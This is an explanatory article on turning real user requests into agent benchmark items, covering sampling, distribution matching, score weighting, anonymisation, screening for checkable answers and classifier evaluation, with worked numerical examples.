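# Building agent benchmarks from real user requests

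## What it means to build a benchmark from user requests

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of test tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and to guess how well a system will do on work it hasn't been tried on. Often experts invent the tasks, and increasingly language models write them. Other benchmarks start from things people really asked, such as search queries, forum posts, and requests to an assistant at work. The builders choose some of these requests and turn them into test questions whose answers someone can check.

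Building a benchmark from user requests is worth the trouble because a good score on tasks nobody wants done is hard to interpret. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage. Starting from real requests can help tests match real usage but doesn't guarantee it, since a request goes through many steps before it becomes a test question.

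### Agents, items and answers

An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as search, a browser, files or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot only replies to a question. To repair a broken script, an agent can open the file, run it, read the error message, edit a line and run it again. An early mistake can therefore spoil everything after it. The model needs a harness, which is software that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and the harness together.

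A benchmark item is one test task. It consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a scoring rule. The instruction is the text the agent receives. The starting environment is whatever the agent finds when it begins, which might be a folder of half-finished code or just a working search tool. The scoring rule turns the agent's result into a pass, a fail or a number. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, write this compactly as

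$$b = (x, E_0, V, m),$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $E_0$ the starting workspace, $V$ a verifier (a program that checks the result by fixed rules) and $m$ some metadata recording what kind of request the item represents.

A verifier can only check what a program can check. For open-ended responses, such as a market analysis, builders often use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model that scores another model's response. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria written for that task.

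It also matters whether the rule is applied to the transcript or the outcome. Anthropic defines the transcript as the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may report in the transcript that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Many scoring rules compare the agent's output with a gold answer, which is the reference answer for the item. For a factual question, the gold answer may be a name, a number or a table. For a task like repairing a script, the nearest equivalent is a known solution that passes every check, which also proves that the task is possible.

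A seed question is a real user request that a builder has chosen as raw material for a benchmark. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the term in *LiveAgentBench* for requests they selected from public websites and apps. Most of the labour of building a benchmark goes into turning seed questions into benchmark items.

A seed question's main weakness tends to be the lack of a checkable answer, meaning one that informed people or a program can judge right or wrong against evidence, and agree on. Agreement is the hard part, because a question fails if specialists answer it differently, however confident each of them is. Anthropic's practical version of the test is that two domain experts should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict on a response. Real questions meet this standard to varying degrees. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) had experts review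 answers to real search queries and gave them a separate label for answers that were correct but debatable.

### Why a raw request won't do

Suppose someone types this to an assistant:

> boiler's packed in again, is it worth fixing or should i just get a heat pump? are the grants still on

The request is invented but realistic, and a competent heating engineer could have a useful conversation with this person. However, it doesn't work as a test question. It is vague, because it gives no make, age or fault. The answer also depends on the country, the size of the house and the money available. Even with all these details, "worth it" has no right answer, because it depends on how much this person minds having the floorboards up or cares about carbon emissions. A request whose best answer depends on taste, values or personal circumstances is a subjective request.

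Only the part about the grants has a plain factual answer, but an agent could find it in one search. A model might even answer without tools, from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Either way, the item would measure very little of the agent's ability to work through a task.

A benchmark builder might turn the request into something like this:

> Using the national energy agency's list of approved products as published on 1 March 2026, list every air-source heat pump rated under 8 kW that qualifies for the full grant, and give the noise level of each in decibels.

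This version of the question can be scored because its gold answer is a table that two careful people would both produce. The fixed date keeps the answer from changing, and the agent has to find the list, filter it and perhaps read a dozen data sheets. But the person with the broken boiler wanted to know what to do about it, and nobody asked this question.

### The steps of the work

Projects differ in the details, but the work usually includes these steps:

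1. Builders collect requests from product logs, public forums or recorded work sessions.
2. They screen out requests with no checkable answer, along with duplicates and anything private or unsafe.
3. Domain experts rewrite the vague requests so that each has one clear reading and includes the context it needs.
4. The builders adjust the difficulty, dropping or hardening questions that a model can answer from memory or with one search.
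5. People settle the gold answer, preferably with more than one of them working it out separately.
6. The builders write the scoring rule and compare its verdicts with human ones.
7. They release a fixed version and later renew it with fresh requests, because web pages change and published questions find their way into training data.

The order of these steps can vary. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) settles the gold answer before adjusting the difficulty, because the time a person needs to compile the answer is evidence of how hard the question is. Some projects also skip steps. For example, a benchmark that scores by rubric may have no gold answers.

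### Three places to get questions

User requests have two rivals as a source of questions, and a designer has to choose between them or mix them.

One way to build a benchmark is to have experts invent the questions. The guidelines in *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) show what builders typically want from them. Contributors had to write original questions in their own verified field, and each question had to be too difficult for non-experts, have a single answer that experts would agree on, and be hard to answer with an ordinary web search. At least one other expert then tried to answer it. This method gives builders a lot of control, because experts can choose questions whose answers can be checked, but it is expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPQA, a well-known set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, cost more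 than $120,000 to put together. The requirements listed above also don't address whether anyone would want to know the answers.

The other alternative is the synthetic question, which a language model writes. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), a model first proposes concepts for questions, each combining a scientific domain, a type of data and some operations. It then plans how to build a question from a concept. The plan must include a way to compute and verify the answer, so the question is designed from the start to have a checkable answer, which a user request may not have. But synthetic questions are not evidence of what people need, even when builders try to make them resemble user requests. The editing instructions in *PaperArena* (2025), for example, require each machine-drafted question to "simulate a genuine user query", which may well make the questions sound natural.

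The boundaries between the sources are blurry in practice. *MiroEval* (2026) combines 65 queries derived from users with 35 machine-generated ones. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) sorts other benchmarks by where their questions came from. Between "experts" and "user requests", it includes "demand-led experts", who write the questions themselves but base them on what people want.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks, distinguishes two senses in which a request can be "real". It can reflect someone's documented need, come from a recorded work session, or both. Tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, are real only in the first sense, because they come from issue reports that people filed about real software and not from recorded sessions. The difference matters for agents because a session also preserves the files and earlier decisions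 that surrounded the request.

### From search logs to agent sessions

The earliest of these question sets came from search engines. WikiQA (2015) and MS MARCO (2016) used Bing queries. For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had put to Google within a short period, and paired each with a Wikipedia page on which an annotator marked the answer, if there was one. Once many people were using chatbots, chat logs became another source. For *WildBench* (2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues picked 1,024 tasks from more than a million chatbot conversations, discarding those that three language models all rated as easy. The same year, Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. A language model scored the prompts for qualities such as specificity and domain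 knowledge, and 500 went into the benchmark. In both benchmarks, the model under test only had to write a reply, which an LLM judge scored. The agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 require more than a reply. WideSearch has agents fill in large tables from the live web, LiveAgentBench adds files, images, video and phone apps, and RealClawBench rebuilds the workspaces of developers who were using a coding agent. ARE-bench (November 2026) moved the starting point to the middle of a session. Its tasks come from researchers' own projects, where a request to repair a failed experiment may depend on a choice of method made many turns earlier, and the folder may still hold outdated drafts and abandoned attempts.

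### What scoring costs

As the heat-pump question shows, each step in this work that makes a request easier to score can also make it less like what the user asked. Screening removes "is it worth fixing", and a benchmark that screens thousands of requests this way contains almost no requests for advice, however common they are in the logs. Rewriting replaces the user's words with an examiner's. The decibel figures are there to make the question harder, although the user showed no interest in noise, and the table is there to suit the scoring rule.

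Benchmark builders differ in how much they edit user requests. Li and colleagues edited open questions for LiveAgentBench until each had one fixed answer, which let them score responses by simple text matching. They concede that the editing left "some unnatural details in the tasks". NashNova Research's experts removed personal information from its financial questions but otherwise kept the users' wording, including informal phrasing, and they wrote no gold answers. This makes scoring harder, because each question needs its own rubric and each response needs an audit of its factual claims. The benchmark still doesn't include every kind of request, because filters had already removed those that made no sense without their context.

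Still, some edits bring a request closer to what the person meant. The instruction in each task of Lin and colleagues' *ARE-bench* includes a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten of them on average. The researcher didn't type that summary because the agent already had the conversation. Without it, a newly started agent would get a less clear request than the original agent did. The summary also makes the task easier to score. *ARE-bench* leaves out requirements that a competent researcher would infer unprompted, so that the instruction doesn't become a list of answers. Whether an edit is harmful depends mostly on whether it supplies something the asker took for granted. By that standard, adding the boiler's model number would be harmless, but adding the decibel figures would not.

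## Collecting requests that represent the users

Agent benchmarks mostly don't reflect the mix of work people do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to builders favouring fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify.

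Usage logs are better evidence of what people would ask of an agent than employment, which is only a rough guide because a manager, for example, may delegate very little to one. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) labelled 14,603 coding sessions from an agent service and applied the same labels to 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the roughly half of sessions that had a task-type label. An agent that was good only at fixing bugs would do much better on SWE-bench than on these users' requests.

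Benchmarks can also cover the same subjects as real requests but differ from them in length. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares the prompt and reply lengths in four benchmarks with those in about 2.2 million requests that one deployment handled in four days. None of the benchmarks reproduced the real spread of lengths on its own.

### Measuring the distance from real use

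To compare whole mixes of tasks, builders can use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. They first sort the logged requests and the benchmark's tasks into the same categories. If $p_c$ is the share of the logs in category $c$, $q_c$ the share of the benchmark, and $m_c$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

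Each sum measures how far one mix is from the average of the mixes. A category with a share of zero in a mix adds nothing to that mix's sum.

Suppose half the logged requests are for new files, a quarter are for looking up data and a quarter are for bug fixes. The benchmark has no file creation at all and consists mostly of bug fixes:

| | New files | Data lookup | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs ($p$) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
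| Benchmark ($q$) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average ($m$) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first sum is ½·log₂2 + ¼·log₂1 + ¼·log₂½ = 0.25. Only the bug fixes contribute to the second sum, which is ¾·log₂1.5 ≈ 0.44. Adding half of each sum gives about 0.34 bits. Total variation, a simpler measure, is the share of tasks that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. Here it is 0.5.

Lv and colleagues used both measures to compare public benchmarks and their own RealClawBench with 76,155 logged sessions of the agent software OpenClaw. They had built RealClawBench from those sessions, so it was likely to match them closely. They therefore repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions from which they had taken no tasks.

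| Benchmark | Kind of task | JSD, original logs | JSD, later logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | rebuilt from OpenClaw sessions | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| WildClawBench | long tasks for OpenClaw | 0.283 | 0.336 |
| Claw-Eval | tasks for autonomous agents | 0.335 | 0.402 |
| WorkArena | office work in web software | 0.607 | 0.710 |
| SWE-bench | problems reported in software projects | 0.615 | 0.640 |
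| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 0.905 | 0.922 |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | tasks on a desktop computer | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RealClawBench also matches the later logs most closely, so its lead isn't just an effect of comparing tasks with the sessions they came from. But both sets of logs come from the same product, and all the users behind the original sessions were employees of one organisation. The table therefore shows how well each benchmark matches demand at one workplace. Of RealClawBench's 281 tasks, 18 involve making a game in a single HTML file, more than the 16 that involve fixing a runtime or compile bug. Developers in general probably have different priorities.

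Lv and colleagues designed their categories around OpenClaw, and they warn against reading too much into the values of 1.000. These values mean that the tasks in WebArena and OSWorld share none of those categories with the logged sessions, but people may still want such tasks done.

The choice of categories affects the other values too. Merging categories can lower the divergence but never raise it, and with only one category every benchmark would score 0. In a separate check using five broad task types, Lv and colleagues measured RealClawBench's divergence from the same 76,155 sessions at only 0.029. The figure is presumably so much lower because those categories are coarser. Values can be compared within a table like the one above, but not between papers that use different categories.

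Lv and colleagues also searched each benchmark's instructions for eight features, such as naming an existing folder or requiring a particular file format. RealClawBench's instructions had 6.4 of the eight on average, compared with 3.9 for SWE-bench and 0.4 for WebArena. But the builders had already rewritten the users' messages, and the rewriting may have added some of these features, so the result is weaker evidence of realism than it looks.

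### Who asks, and what gets lost

Company logs are the most direct source of requests, because they record what people typed when they wanted something done. But they cover only people who chose that product, and those people learn what it does well. Someone whose agent has got a spreadsheet wrong twice probably won't ask a third time, so logs are likely to understate demand for whatever the product does badly. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took the tasks in *K-Bench* from about 18,000 sessions on K-Dense Web, an agent for scientific work. They acknowledge that this traffic is not a random sample of science. Of the 178 tasks they used, 118 came from the life sciences or medicine and only 17 from chemistry and materials.

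Requests taken from logs also lose context. Brueckner and colleagues kept each user's first message and its attachments but discarded the follow-up messages, where users might have explained what they meant. Shi and colleagues found that logs of coding sessions include what the agent's tools returned but not the full contents of the user's workspace.

In a closed product test, a company lets invited people try an unreleased product. This produces the same kind of log from a narrower group. The testers are likely to be keen on the technology, and some of their requests will be attempts to find the product's limits rather than work they need done. But the company knows who they are and can ask them what they meant.

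Public forums and social media can supply requests from people who have never used an agent. For LiveAgentBench, Li and colleagues gathered questions from general question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Zhihu, programmers' forums such as Stack Overflow, social media, and comments on short videos. These sources overrepresent people who are comfortable posting in public. Posters are also writing to other people, often for opinions or experience, so they don't ask for chores such as renaming 200 files. Private material is missing as well, because few people would post their employment contract. When a category had no user request, Li and colleagues had annotators write a task from their own experience, so some items in the benchmark may not have come from users.

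Builders can also recruit professionals or whole organisations. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies that use AI agents in their core business and turned their requirements into 94 tasks. Builders can ask such partners to clarify vague requirements, and the tasks keep the mixture of documents that a real job involves. But these companies had already decided that agents were worth using and were willing to let researchers in. Tasks collected this way also show what kinds of work come up, but not how often.

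A survey of a profession can show how much of its work each kind of task takes up. For *XBENCH*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts about how they divide their working week and how important each task is. They then sorted the tasks by whether AI could do them and whether anyone could score the result. In recruitment, gathering information typically takes more than half of a recruiter's time and effort. Much of the rest is communication, such as negotiating salaries. They left communication out because they had no automatic way to test it. Their benchmark has 50 recruitment tasks from headhunters' business and 50 marketing tasks that involve finding suitable influencers to advertise a client's product.

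Unlike a log, a survey can uncover work that nobody yet gives to an agent. But it depends on what experts remember and consider important. It also doesn't record how anyone would phrase a request, so Chen and colleagues still had to collect tasks from actual business. They chose their professions partly by market size, so work that earns little money was unlikely to be included.

None of these sources represents users in general, so builders have to decide whose requests the benchmark should represent. A bank testing an assistant for its own customers should probably use its own logs, even if they are biased, because they contain requests from the people the assistant will serve.

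### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to draw requests at random, which prevents builders from picking favourites. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions this way, then dropped the 22 that at least one of their nine models had failed to complete, mostly because a model refused on safety grounds. Their benchmark therefore doesn't cover requests near the limits of what models will agree to do. A plain random draw also provides little information about rare requests, since a category with 1% of the traffic will supply about two sessions out of 200.

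Some builders draw a similar number of requests from each day, as Shi and colleagues did when collecting their sessions. This prevents one unusual day, such as the day of a stock market crash, from dominating the sample, but it also overrepresents quiet days. If 1,000 people write on Monday and 200 on Sunday, each Sunday request is five times as likely to be picked as each Monday request.

In stratified sampling, builders decide in advance how many requests to take from each category. Shi and colleagues labelled each session in six ways, including the type of task and the role of the user, and gave every label a quota based on its share of the logs. With 300 places to fill, a label found on 10% of sessions gets 30. Their program then repeatedly picks the session with the highest score, which is the sum of the unfilled fractions of its labels' quotas. For example, a task type with 10 of its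 30 places left adds 1/3 to a session's score, and a user role whose quota is full adds nothing.

The candidates matched the logs closely, with a total variation between 0.006 and 0.023 on the six sets of labels, compared with 0.23 to 0.79 for SWE-bench. The program was designed to produce this match, so the match isn't independent evidence that the tasks are realistic. The figures describe the 300 candidates, not the 129 tasks that remained after further screening.

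A cap on requests per user stops a few heavy users from dominating the sample, but it also makes the sample represent people more than traffic. A minimum for rare categories lets builders see how agents fail at unusual work. Lv and colleagues sampled common categories in proportion to their share of the logs and set a minimum for rare ones, but several of the finer categories still ended up with only two or three tasks. They also drew their sample before filtering it for quality, so that the filters couldn't change what it was meant to represent. Filters can still remove more of one category than another, but sampling first makes that loss visible.

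*AgenticFinBench* combines several of these methods. NashNova Research started with 14,697 financial requests from a 30-day period and a separate collection of 23,731 records, and ended up with 230 questions in three batches:

- The first 44 questions come from a random draw across days, using the earliest usable question in each session.
- The next 146 come from a stratified sample with at most three questions per user. Before drawing it, NashNova Research cut the 14,697 requests to 3,367. It removed 7,075 for unsuitable length or subject and 1,110 because they depended on earlier conversation.
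- The last 40 are from the separate collection. People picked them by hand, looking for self-contained English questions with checkable content.

NashNova Research states that the result is not a probability sample, which is one where every request has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Questions that depended on earlier conversation had no chance of selection, and the chance for questions in the hand-picked batch is unknown. The 230 questions can still show which of two agents does better on them, but not how well either agent would do on the full traffic.

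### Weighting the scores

If builders know how common each category is in real use, they can correct for an unbalanced sample when they calculate the scores. Lv and colleagues define a distribution-weighted score for an agent $A$, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$S(A) = \sum_c \hat p(c)\cdot\frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{b\in B_c} V_b(A(b)).$$

Here $B_c$ is the set of benchmark tasks in category $c$, and $V_b(A(b))$ is 1 if the agent passes task $b$ and 0 if it fails, so the inner part is the agent's pass rate in the category. The formula multiplies this rate by $\hat p(c)$, the category's estimated share of real use, and adds up the results across categories.

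Weighting can change which agent comes first. The pass rates below are the ones Lv and colleagues measured for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The shares of real use are invented, for a workplace where people mostly want new files:

| Task type | Share of benchmark | Assumed share of use | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File creation | 20.3% | 40% | 66.1% | 70.2% |
| Code fixing | 22.4% | 20% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
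| Querying data or code | 31.3% | 20% | 68.6% | 64.4% |
| Command execution | 8.5% | 10% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Project building | 17.4% | 10% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| **Score by benchmark share** | | | **65.8%** | **65.0%** |
| **Score by assumed use** | | | **65.4%** | **66.0%** |

Opus 4.7 leads on the benchmark as released because querying is the benchmark's largest category, but GPT-5.5 leads at the imagined workplace because it is better at creating files. With only 281 tasks, both leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a leaderboard would still rank one model above the other.

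When a common kind of request has few tasks, weighting makes the score depend heavily on each of them. RealClawBench has 24 command-execution tasks. If such requests made up 40% of real use, each of these tasks would count for 1.7 percentage points of the weighted score, compared with 0.36 in a plain average, and one faulty task could reorder the leaderboard. Weighting also can't make up for a category with no tasks. If the builders have removed every request for advice, the weighted score won't measure how well an agent gives it.

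### Consent and names

People who type a request into a product don't usually expect it to become a test question. Shi and colleagues used sessions only from people who had signed an agreement or consent form allowing research use. Such consent is the clearest basis for using logs, but people with confidential work are probably the most likely to refuse, so their requests would be underrepresented. For RealClawBench, the organisation authorised the use of its employees' sessions under its own data rules. Public posts can be collected without access to anyone's logs, but a search for the exact wording can lead to the person who wrote it, and perhaps to replies that contain the answer.

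Builders then have to remove or replace personal details in the text. For *AgenticFinBench*, experts removed them by hand. Lv and colleagues replaced names, accounts and file paths, and swapped private files for stand-ins that behave the same way. People then reviewed every task, and the team rejected those it couldn't make safe without changing their meaning. *MiroEval* went further and rewrote its user queries to anonymise them.

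Replacing a name is harmless if the name is incidental. "Fix the script Priya sent me" is the same task with another name, as long as the name is also changed in the files. But suppose a tenant asks whether their letting agency, Quillfen Lettings, belongs to an official complaints scheme. If the benchmark builder substitutes an invented firm, the AI agent has nothing to find. Substituting another real firm keeps the question answerable, but the builder then needs a new gold answer. The difficulty may also change, because a national chain has more information about it online than a local office.

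Some tasks consist almost entirely of personal details. In one type of recruitment task, Chen and colleagues give the agent a person's name and part of their career history and ask for the rest. The example in their paper is a developer at "Company A" who studied at "University A". An agent couldn't research someone from these placeholders, so the version used for testing presumably names real institutions.

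Brueckner and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the requests unchanged, including the names and attached files. They sent the messages and attachments to nine outside model providers without first checking for personal information, using connections set up not to store the data. They relied on terms of service that allow the company to analyse what users submit, and didn't notify the users separately. But the team can't publish the tasks, so nobody outside the company can test a new model on them.

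## Screening out requests whose answers cannot be checked

Many of the requests in a log have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used a language model to sort short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) looked only at requests for information, in four collections of chatbot conversations. A classifier trained on queries that people had labelled classed 60% of these requests as analytical, a category that covers comparisons, advice and judgement as well as how-to questions.

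Neither result gives the share of requests that a benchmark can't score. *Artificial Hivemind* counts well-scoped writing tasks as closed-ended, though readers could disagree about the quality of the writing. In WildSEEK, "Foods high in protein" counts as a factual query, but nobody could say when an answer was complete. Some how-to questions do have checkable answers, because someone can follow the instructions and see whether they work. Builders therefore need a separate test for checkability.

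### The test a request has to pass

A request has a checkable answer if it meets four conditions:

1. It has one correct answer, or a closed set of answers that someone could list in full.
2. The answer won't change while the benchmark is in use.
3. Everyone involved can get at the evidence, either on the public web or in files that come with the task.
4. The wording is clear enough that two informed people, working separately, would agree on the answer.

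When the agent has to produce something, the first condition applies to the requirements, not the product. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) point out in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that the infinitude of primes has at least 200 known proofs. A request for one is still checkable, because mathematicians can agree on whether a given proof is valid.

Wong and colleagues wrote their own version of the test for WideSearch, as six principles that every task must satisfy:

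- **Breadth:** the agent has to gather many separate facts, which takes many searches.
- **Invariance:** the answer stays the same over time and doesn't depend on geography, ideology or culture.
- **Verifiability:** a fixed set of facts settles whether a response is right.
- **Public access:** ordinary search engines lead to all the information.
- **Reliance on tools:** a model can't answer from parametric knowledge.
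- **Diversity:** the tasks cover many industries.

Only invariance, verifiability and public access affect whether an answer can be checked. Breadth and reliance on tools concern difficulty, and diversity is a property of the whole benchmark. It helps to separate these criteria when screening, because an easy request with a checkable answer may still be worth making harder later.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) restricted its 900 research questions to objective ones with a definitive answer, either a single item or a set. Its prompts are meant to name a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census. Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the reference answer. If a reviewer's answer differed, the team worked out whether the reference was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous questions. This tests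 the fourth condition better than reading a question and judging it clear, because people often don't notice that a question has a second meaning until someone else answers it.

Both benchmarks use dates to keep answers stable. One WideSearch task asks for every Taylor Swift concert between 1 January 2010 and 1 May 2025, so its 533-row answer won't grow. But one *DeepSearchQA* question asks, without giving a date, which cities in a certain state have Amtrak stations, so a new station could change the answer. Web pages can also go offline even when a question has a date, so Gupta and colleagues expect to review their questions periodically.

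### Why requests fail

If a request is a matter of taste, its answer cannot be checked, however much detail the user supplies. The reviewers' instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, rule out subjective questions and questions about what is ethical. Benchmark builders who want to keep such requests have to score them differently, usually with a rubric.

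A missing detail is easier to deal with. Kirsten and colleagues separate questions that have several answers because something is unspecified from questions that stay open even when fully specified. "Which continent is the most diverse?" is the first kind, since the answer depends on the kind of diversity, and "Write a poem about AI" is the second. Builders can add the missing detail if the conversation or the user's files show what the person meant, but if they would have to guess, they are writing a new request.

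Requests that depend on personal circumstances may leave out dozens of details, many of them private. Builders can invent a person and state the relevant facts. This works only if the remaining question is factual, such as whether an invented applicant meets a course's published entry requirement. It does not work for asking whether the applicant would enjoy the course, because that question has no answer.

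A request for a forecast has no correct answer yet. Builders could run the agents now and score them after the event, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts. An agent that gave a 70% chance of rain was not necessarily wrong if the day stayed dry. Fair scoring takes many forecasts with stated probabilities, and every agent has to answer before the outcomes are known. Unless the benchmark is about forecasting, it is simpler to drop these requests.

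Some questions have a definite answer that changes over time. The usual remedy is to add a date to the question, and *Humanity's Last Exam* requires a time limit in questions about law. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses another method for finance, where people usually want the current figure. It keeps the wording of each question fixed, for example asking for a company's latest return on equity, and runs a short program every day to look up the answer in a professional data service. Over three days, 70% of the correct answers changed. This method keeps the word "latest", which a date would replace, but it works only if a trusted database holds the answer. Because the answers change, a fair comparison between agents also has to use the same day's answers.

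Finally, some actions leave no visible result. If a user asks an agent to monitor a delivery and nothing goes wrong, an agent that checked on it regularly may leave everything in the same state as one that did nothing. Builders can sometimes supply a stand-in service, such as a test mailbox where a message would appear. Otherwise they have to drop the request.

The requests in this table are invented, and several have more than one problem:

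| Invented request | Problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Which universities should I apply to for a civil engineering master's, and are my grades enough?" | Personal circumstances, missing grades, requirements that change | Convert the part about entry requirements; drop the advice |
| "Will the new ring road push up house prices in our village?" | Forecast | Drop |
| "What's the minimum wage for a 17-year-old?" | Changes over time; no country | Convert by adding a country and date |
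| "Make my wedding speech funnier" | Taste | Score with a rubric, or drop |
| "Write a script that names my holiday photos by the date they were taken" | None, once the date format is fixed | Keep; check the file names it produces |
| "the export's broken again, can you sort it" | Missing details | Convert if the saved files show which export; otherwise drop |
| "Ring the dentist and move my appointment to next week" | No visible result | Convert with a stand-in booking system, or drop |
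| "Did my old firm pay me less than the rest of my team?" | Private evidence | Drop |

In the university request, "should" depends on what the applicant wants from the degree, and "enough" depends on grades the message doesn't give. If a domain expert rewrites the request as a question about published requirements, the builders should record the change and not count the new question as a request for advice.

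### Filtering in stages

Reading every request takes a lot of work, so builders usually start with the filters that take the least. Simple rules can remove duplicates, greetings and messages in the wrong language. Builders then use a language model to screen the remaining requests, and people review the ones that pass.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used all three stages to select unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Rules based on age, views and votes cut about 3 million unanswered questions to 33,916, a language-model filter cut those to 7,685, and human review left 500. The model judged whether each question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective, and how difficult it was. It made each yes-or-no judgement three times, and a question had to pass every time.

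Requiring agreement keeps out more bad questions, but it also removes more good ones. Suppose a model correctly judges that a good question meets a criterion 90% of the time. If its judgements were independent, the question would pass all three judgements on one criterion 73% of the time (0.9³), and all nine judgements on the three criteria only 39% of the time. Repeated calls to one model tend to produce the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but builders should measure it.

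All the questions left in *UQ* after filtering counted as objective, because the filter had removed the others. The numbers don't show how many Stack Exchange questions lack an objective answer, because the filter also removed easy questions, and for many sites the last stage took the questions with the most votes.

A model can decide some cases and leave the rest to experts. For *Cookie-Bench*, a benchmark for building web pages, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model check each request on seven points. The model rejected requests that were unsafe, exposed private information, couldn't run in an ordinary browser or contained contradictions. It accepted those that passed all seven checks and sent the rest, including requests with unclear intent, to experts. The experts also re-examined a sample of the model's acceptances and rejections. Unless someone checks the rejections, good requests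 that the model wrongly rejected will go unnoticed.

The model also needs a precise rule. The prompt in *iAgentBench* (2026) accepts a question only if the supplied evidence supports a single best answer and the question isn't subjective, interpretive or dependent on perspective. A rule like this can still leave borderline cases. For example, readers may disagree about whether the ambiguity of a contract clause is a matter of interpretation or a settled legal point. A builder should therefore add examples of accepted and rejected questions to the prompt.

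### Measuring the classifier

To find out how well a classifier works, people label a sample of requests without seeing its verdicts. Here is an invented result for 200 requests drawn at random:

| | People: checkable | People: not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: checkable** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Classifier: not checkable** | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is the share of accepted requests that people also consider checkable, which here is 40/50, or 80%. Recall is the share of all checkable requests that the classifier accepts, which is 40/60, or 67%. The two sets of labels match on 170 of the 200 requests, so agreement is 85%.

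That 85% is less impressive than it looks, because most requests aren't checkable. A classifier that rejected everything would match the human labels 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the classifier and the people assigned labels at random, but each at their actual rates, both would say "checkable" with a probability of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and both would say "not checkable" with a probability of 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Expected agreement $p_e$ is therefore 0.60. With observed agreement $p_o$ of 0.85,

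$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.85-0.60}{1-0.60} = 0.625.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The classifier that rejected everything would score 0.

Kappa weights both kinds of error equally, but they affect a benchmark differently. Human reviewers will probably catch the 10 requests that the classifier wrongly accepted, but they won't see the 20 it wrongly rejected. Those 20 may all be of one kind, such as messages with slang or spelling mistakes, so calculating recall separately for different kinds of request is worthwhile.

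Recall is also easy to overestimate. Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 requests and rejects 9,000, and people check 100 from each pile. They find 80 checkable requests among the accepted ones and 10 among the rejected ones. Recall calculated directly from this sample would be 80/90, or 89%. But the rejected pile is nine times as large, so the full log contains an estimated 800 checkable requests that were accepted and 900 that were rejected. Estimated recall is therefore only 47%. *MiroEval* reports precision above 90% and kappa above 0.74 among three annotators who checked a sample of its queries. These are good results, but they don't measure how many suitable queries the filters discarded.

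A classifier can also do well overall and badly on one class. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. Its classifier found 78% of the conversations that a person had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing were correct. Its estimate of the share of expressing conversations was therefore probably too high, and the study treats it as an upper bound.

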